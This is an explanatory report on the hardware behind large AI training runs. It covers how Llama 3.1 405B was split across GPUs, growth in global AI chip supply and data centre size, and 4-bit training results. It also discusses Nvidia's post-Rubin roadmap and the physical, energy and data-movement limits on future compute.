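No single GPU could hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B during training. The chips have to store the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per weight in total. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 6.5 terabytes, enough to fill 81 H100s. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work across GPUs.

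In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch. At the end of every step, the copies average their calculated changes so that they all continue with the same weights. With an efficient averaging method, each chip sends about twice as much data as its own changes contain, however many copies there are.

Tensor parallelism divides every matrix among a group of chips. The chips all work on the same tokens, and each computes part of the result. They must add up their partial results before the calculation can continue, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

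Pipeline parallelism, described earlier, places successive groups of layers on different chips. Each group sends its output vectors to the next group and error signals to the previous one.

Meta used all three methods to train Llama 3.1 405B. Eight GPUs shared each matrix, 16 such groups held successive layers, and 128 copies of this arrangement divided the batch, using 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs in total. The table gives rough estimates of the traffic between GPUs, assuming 16-bit numbers. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, and each token's vector had 16,384 numbers.

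| Method | What a chip sends | Gigabytes per step | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Changes to its weights | 13 | 50 | 0.25 s |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer | 237 | 450 | 0.53 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | Output vectors and error signals | 1.1 | 50 | 0.02 s |

Tensor parallelism creates by far the most traffic, so Meta kept it among the eight GPUs inside one server, where each chip can send 450 gigabytes per second. A whole training step took about six seconds, and the same exchange over the network between servers would have taken 4.7 seconds per step. Data parallelism suits slow links much better, because the chips exchange gradients only once per step and can start sending them during the backward pass.

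Pipeline parallelism requires little communication between chips, but they spend time waiting for each other. With 16 groups of layers and 16 texts, each chip would be idle 48% of the time. Developers can reduce the idle time to about 10% by giving each chip eight single layers from different parts of the model instead of one continuous block, but the chips then send vectors eight times as often.

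Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten these exchanges, so performance came to depend on the links between GPUs too. If 0.8 seconds of a 6.1-second step is communication that the chips can't overlap with other work, making the arithmetic five times faster shortens the step only to 1.9 seconds, a speedup of 3.3. Nvidia has therefore improved the links along with the chips. The rate at which a GPU exchanges data with its neighbours rose fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, and the number of GPUs on such fast links rose from eight to 72.

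### The total supply of computing power

Researchers measure the total supply of computing power in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit throughput, without sparsity, by the H100's. Epoch AI notes that this method ignores differences in memory and software and is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. An older estimate by Epoch AI, a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, is higher because it includes that rush. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin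 by the end of July 2026, so any slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Better chips contributed more to this growth than to the growth of the largest training runs. If performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending has to rise by a factor of about 1.7 for the total to grow by a factor of 2.5. Gains in performance per dollar then account for 44% of the doublings, about twice their share for training runs. Their share is smaller for training runs because spending on the largest runs has grown much faster than spending on chips as a whole, while performance per dollar has improved at nearly the same rate in both cases.

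Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, since Epoch AI assumes installation takes three to six months. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, up from 400,000 a year earlier. If each trained as fast as an H100 at 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could have completed a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 16 days. Companies need the rest of their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a company's largest training run is a poor measure of its total computing power.

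Single sites have grown even faster than total sales. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimates rely partly on satellite images and permits, so the growth rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
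| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,500,000 |

At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could finish the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. It would probably take longer, because a company may not use a whole site as one cluster, and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. In Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, the largest cluster with a published size is still the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

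Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of total AI computing power in data through late 2025, and Google's and Amazon's chips provided most of the rest. Google owned the most computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, though all except Meta rent much of theirs to other companies.

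TPUs supply a fast-growing share of new AI computing power. Broadcom, which produces them for Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, report that this was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Sales of all AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. If those sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, TPUs made up a quarter or slightly more of the new supply by mid-2026, and that part of the supply does not depend on progress in Nvidia's GPUs.

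## Forecasts and physical limits

Nvidia can't repeat most of its thousandfold gain. Instruction overhead is already down to about 11%, the shortest number format has only four bits, and hardly any developers use structured sparsity. Future gains will have to come mainly from better manufacturing, larger packages, more power and faster links between chips. Each has limits, and researchers have tried to estimate when chips will reach them.

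### Training with four bits

Going from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles a Blackwell chip's peak speed and triples Blackwell Ultra's. In 2024 there was some reason to think that this wouldn't help training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits per number. They found that removing bits harms a model in much the same way as removing weights:

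effective weights = weights × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant fitted to the paper's results. The formula includes a cube because rounding affects three sets of numbers: the weights, the values passed between layers, and the stored attention vectors. If γ were 2, for example, a model would keep 95% of its effective weights at 8 bits, 65% at 4 bits and 25% at 2 bits.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation requires is proportional to the number of bits. On that assumption, 7 or 8 bits gave the best model for any amount of compute, and a model with fewer than 4 bits would have to be more than four times as large to compensate. But their models had at most 1.7 billion weights and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. They also fitted the formula to integers, and its predictions for floating-point numbers were less accurate at 4 bits.

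Nvidia then tried 4-bit training on a much larger scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights that the company trained twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once mostly in 8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at writing code, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end.

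Linear layers do most of the matrix products. Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in 16 bits because training failed when all of them used 4 bits. It also rounded some numbers at random. The 4-bit format can represent 1 and 1.5 but nothing in between, so 1.2 becomes 1.5 with a probability of 40% and 1 with a probability of 60%. The average is still 1.2, so the errors tend to cancel out over many steps instead of pushing the weights in one direction.

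Most later experiments found smaller gaps, including those on Nvidia's models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and a comparison of methods in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 experiment compared 4-bit training with 8-bit, and the others compared it with 16-bit.

| Model | Weights used per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
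| Nvidia's 2025 experiment | 12 billion | slightly over 1.5% |
| Agrusa's dense model | 8 billion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa's model with experts | 3 billion | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | under 1% |
| Larger Nemotron 3 test model | 8 billion | under 0.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | under 0.4% on average |

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but about 1/140 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia never trained the whole model in 16 bits, so it estimated the difference in loss from 16-bit training indirectly. It copied the model at three points during the run, continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching an earlier model to 8 bits near the end of training lowered the loss but didn't improve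 test scores, so Nvidia used its 4-bit method for the whole run.

Removing even a small increase in loss can take much more training. In the 2025 experiments, Nvidia also tried MXFP4, a cruder 4-bit format, on a model with 8 billion weights. Its loss gap was about 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for Nvidia's own format, and it needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as Nvidia's format. If each percentage point always takes 36% more training to remove, a gap of 0.4% takes about 13% more, which reduces a twofold speedup to 1.8-fold.

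Actual speedups can be much smaller than the increase in peak speed. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a model with 4 billion weights was only about 20% faster in 4 bits than in 16, although the peak speed is at least four times as high. If the 4-bit matrix products sped up by at least that factor and nothing else got faster, they took no more than about 22% of the original time. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix products, so they should gain more.

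4-bit training is probably the last big gain from using fewer bits per number, because going lower looks unpromising. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with as little as 1 bit, but the best results for the resources used came at about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar's formula fits floating-point training poorly, and that beyond some point extra data makes a low-precision model worse. These are mostly small experiments, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

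### Nvidia's roadmap after Rubin

Nvidia can keep adding dies to a package, as it plans to do with Rubin Ultra, the four-die chip it announced for 2027. This satisfies a version of Huang's law that measures performance per package, but a buyer who pays twice as much for twice the silicon gets no more computing power per dollar.

Nvidia planned to put 144 of these chips in a new rack called Kyber. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be more than a year late and arrive in 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The cause was a problem with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск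 стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) calls the stopgap NVL72×2, a name that suggests two linked racks of 72 GPUs.

Nvidia denied that its Kyber rack was delayed and said its roadmap hadn't changed (Levi Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but didn't address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan told Tu that any delay was unlikely to change the plans for the chips themselves (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

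A delay to the larger rack would matter less than a delay to the chip, since Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in racks of 72 GPUs. The larger rack would mainly help inference, and its benefit there is limited. Spreading DeepSeek R1's weights over 72 GPUs instead of eight saves about 9 milliseconds each time the GPUs read them, but going from 72 to 144 saves only another 0.6 milliseconds.

Memory is a more immediate constraint. It already accounts for most of the component cost of AI chips, and Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least early 2028. Power per chip can't keep rising indefinitely either. A data centre with a fixed power supply saves only space and some communication by using chips that are twice as fast but use twice as much electricity.

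Cheaper transistors used to offset such costs, but it is less certain that they still will. In 2022, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* noted that some industry analysts expected transistors from the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, to cost more than those from its 5-nanometre process. If they are right, fitting more transistors on a die does not necessarily make each one cheaper.

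### When transistors stop shrinking

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast the end of progress in GPUs of the present kind. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. They found that two quantities explain nearly all of the variation in FP32 speed:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log10(cores) − 0.397 × log10(process size in nanometres)

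Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the historical trends in process size and in the number of cores, the GPU's small arithmetic units, until each reached a limit. They assumed that process size can't fall below about 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom, and will probably stop shrinking between that and 3 nanometres. Once it stops, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, and the lowest number in the data was 600,000 per core.

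In the median forecast, transistors reach their smallest size around 2030 and cores reach their limit around 2033. FP32 speed then levels off between 100 and 1,000 trillion operations per second. Most simulations reach this plateau between 2027 and 2035.

The formula works reasonably well for later chips. For the H100, with 16,896 cores and a 5-nanometre process, it gives 47 trillion operations per second, while the actual peak is 67 trillion. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also expected the fastest GPUs to double in speed every 2.7 years, and FP32 speed doubled every 2.6 years from the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, reaches about 105 trillion operations per second, just inside the range predicted for the plateau.

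Other parts of the forecast look weaker. Nvidia hasn't been reducing the number of transistors per core, which rose from 2.6 million in the K20X to 4.7 million in the H100 because the company used many of the new transistors for tensor cores and caches. The model leaves out tensor cores, so its plateau doesn't apply to the arithmetic that AI developers use most. Blackwell Ultra already does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, well above the highest FP32 speed in the forecast.

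Process size is also a poor measure of how much further transistors can shrink. Names such as "3 nanometres" no longer describe the size of any part. In the 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart, and a 2022 industry roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same ratio in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Chip makers could fit more by stacking layers of transistors, which the forecast also leaves out, but stacked layers are harder to cool.

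### The energy limit

Electricity sets a different limit, which applies to tensor cores too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule conventional chips could ever do. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

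energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance of the wires × V²)

The study assumes that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The low figure is for a bare multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, while the high figure includes control circuits and other overhead. Wires may be the harder problem because their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Most of the savings therefore have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. The study allows the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, but leakage and slower switching, the problems that ended Dennard scaling, make the low end difficult to reach.

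Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The comparison with the H100 assumes that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Real chips save less energy than that when they use shorter numbers. The ordinary B200 does only about four times as many operations per joule in 4 bits as in 16, so the estimate is about 130 times its efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic and about 520 times its efficiency in 4-bit.

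At the recent rate of 40% a year, a 130-fold gain would take 14 or 15 years. If the true limit is one-fifth as high, chips would reach it in about ten years. The energy limit is therefore unlikely to stop progress before the mid-2030s, though improvements may well become harder before then.

The limit also caps performance per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. A chip 207 times as efficient would use about $14.50 of electricity for the same work. Even if such chips were free, at the same electricity price a dollar would buy only about 2,300 times as many 16-bit operations as in 2023. The estimate doesn't cover radically different designs, such as reversible circuits that recover most of the energy they use, but nobody has shown that these can compete in practice.

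### How large a training run can get

Developers can also run into limits on how many chips can work together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest model that developers could train in three months. They assumed a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks of layers and 20 training tokens per weight. That ratio of tokens to weights is a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute.

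The layers run in order, with two matrix products per block in each direction, and even on an unlimited number of GPUs, one product and the exchange that follows it take about 9 microseconds. A step therefore takes at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, enough to process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the model has 4.3 × 10^14 weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding GPUs can't fit a larger run into three months.

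Utilisation starts to fall much earlier, because GPUs have to wait for data from each other. The next table shows how large a run can be before utilisation drops below 80% of what one GPU achieves alone. It covers models that use all their weights for every token.

| Assumptions | Largest efficient run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
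| All H100s on the fast links used inside a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Shorter delays and fast links | 5 × 10^31 |
| H100s in servers of eight, with much larger batches | 3 × 10^33 |

Faster arithmetic alone doesn't raise the limit. The limit for the older A100 is 3 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly higher than for the H100, because the links between servers didn't speed up as much as the chips. Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs should raise the limit, since they put many more chips on fast links.

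Batch size affects the limit most. In the simplest version of the calculation, the limit grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so doubling the batch allows a run four times as large. Meta's largest batches for Llama 3.1 405B had about 17 million tokens, and the model has 126 layers. That ratio is 3.3 times as high as the study assumes and would raise the limit about 11-fold. But it isn't clear how quickly the largest useful batch grows with model size.

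The baseline limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is about 21 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Developers will reach it in about two years if the largest run grows fivefold a year, or in nearly two and a half if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate since GPT-3. Cost may become a problem at about the same time. At 40% utilisation and the 2024 H100 rental price of $3.50 an hour, a run of that size would cost about $49 billion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the same rental price, so cost will probably stop developers long before the minimum time per step does.

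### Will growth slow down?

Hruska's objection that the record was too short is somewhat weaker now than in 2020. The Chip Letter replied that eleven years of improvement were enough to give Huang some credit, and Rubin has since extended the series to almost 14 years. But Moore's law is a good reason for caution, since Moore had to halve his original rate after ten years. Nvidia's series also contains fewer than a dozen generations.

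The evidence on number formats, instruction overhead and sparsity supports Hruska's other objection, that the easy improvements would run out. But growth hasn't slowed yet. Without sparsity, the peak 8-bit throughput of Nvidia's leading package doubled about every 1.3 years from the A100 to the H100, and at about the same rate from the H100 to Rubin. The more recent growth relied on a second die and more power, so it may be harder to sustain.

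According to Nvidia, Dally expects further gains from simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. His forecast for simpler formats now looks too optimistic, at least for training. Sparsity could still help if Nvidia found a form that developers want to use. Memory and communication are the most promising, since they often limit real programs even when the arithmetic units are fast enough. Gains there would improve whole-system benchmarks but not peak FLOP/s.

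Suppose Hruska's proposed test starts with the A100, which could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. The weak version of Huang's law then requires more than 20,000 trillion in 2030, and the strong version 639,000 trillion.

| Rubin's peak, trillion operations per second | Further gain needed for the weak version | Further gain needed for the strong version |
|---|---|---|
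| 16,700 in 8 bits | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 50,000 in 4 bits | none | 13 times |

Nvidia will almost certainly pass the weak test. The strong test looks out of reach at 8-bit precision, because performance would have to double about every nine months. At 4-bit precision, it would have to double every 1.1 years, about as fast as in the past. Rubin Ultra's four dies would provide one of the 3.7 doublings needed, but the rest would probably have to come without lowering precision further, so Nvidia will most likely fail the strong test at 4 bits too.

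The Chip Letter's milder law, in which growth slows but stays above Moore's law, fits the physical limits better than either version. It would be testable if it required performance per dollar to grow by a factor of at least 1.41 a year, which is Moore's rate. If that held, a five-year forecast based on the recent factor of 1.49 would be at most about 30% too high.

### What a slowdown would do to AI forecasts

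A sharper slowdown is possible, since performance per dollar grew only 6% a year between early 2023 and mid-2024. The table shows how much compute a developer's largest training run could use after five years, relative to today. The first row uses recent growth in training costs and in performance per dollar.

| Annual growth in spending | Annual growth in performance per dollar | Compute after five years |
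|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1.49 times | 3,900 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.2 times | 1,300 times |
| 3.5 times | none | 530 times |
| 2 times | 1.49 times | 240 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 80 times |
| none | 1.49 times | 7 times |

If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 1.49, developers end up with about a third as much compute and reach the 3,900-fold increase nine months later. If spending grows by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3.5, they end up with about a sixteenth as much compute, and the delay is more than two and a half years. Even a complete halt in hardware progress would have a smaller effect than this slowdown in spending.

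Spending is also less likely to keep growing at its current pace. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run today would be followed in five years by a $525 billion one.

The first row also conflicts with the limits on data movement. A run 3,900 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's would take 3.7 × 10^30 FLOP, almost 200 times the size at which utilisation starts to fall on H100 clusters. Without much better links or larger batches, a forecast based only on spending and chip prices would overestimate the compute developers could use.

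Long-term forecasts also depend on where hardware progress ends. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when developers could train transformative AI assumes that the price of computation levels off after falling about a millionfold from 2020, as Epoch AI reports. This looks too optimistic for conventional chips. At today's electricity price, Ho's energy estimate allows performance per dollar to rise about 2,300-fold for 16-bit operations, or about 36,000-fold if developers switch to 4-bit operations. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, a 2,300-fold gain would take about 19 years, so the rate of improvement matters far more than the ceiling for a forecast of the next decade.
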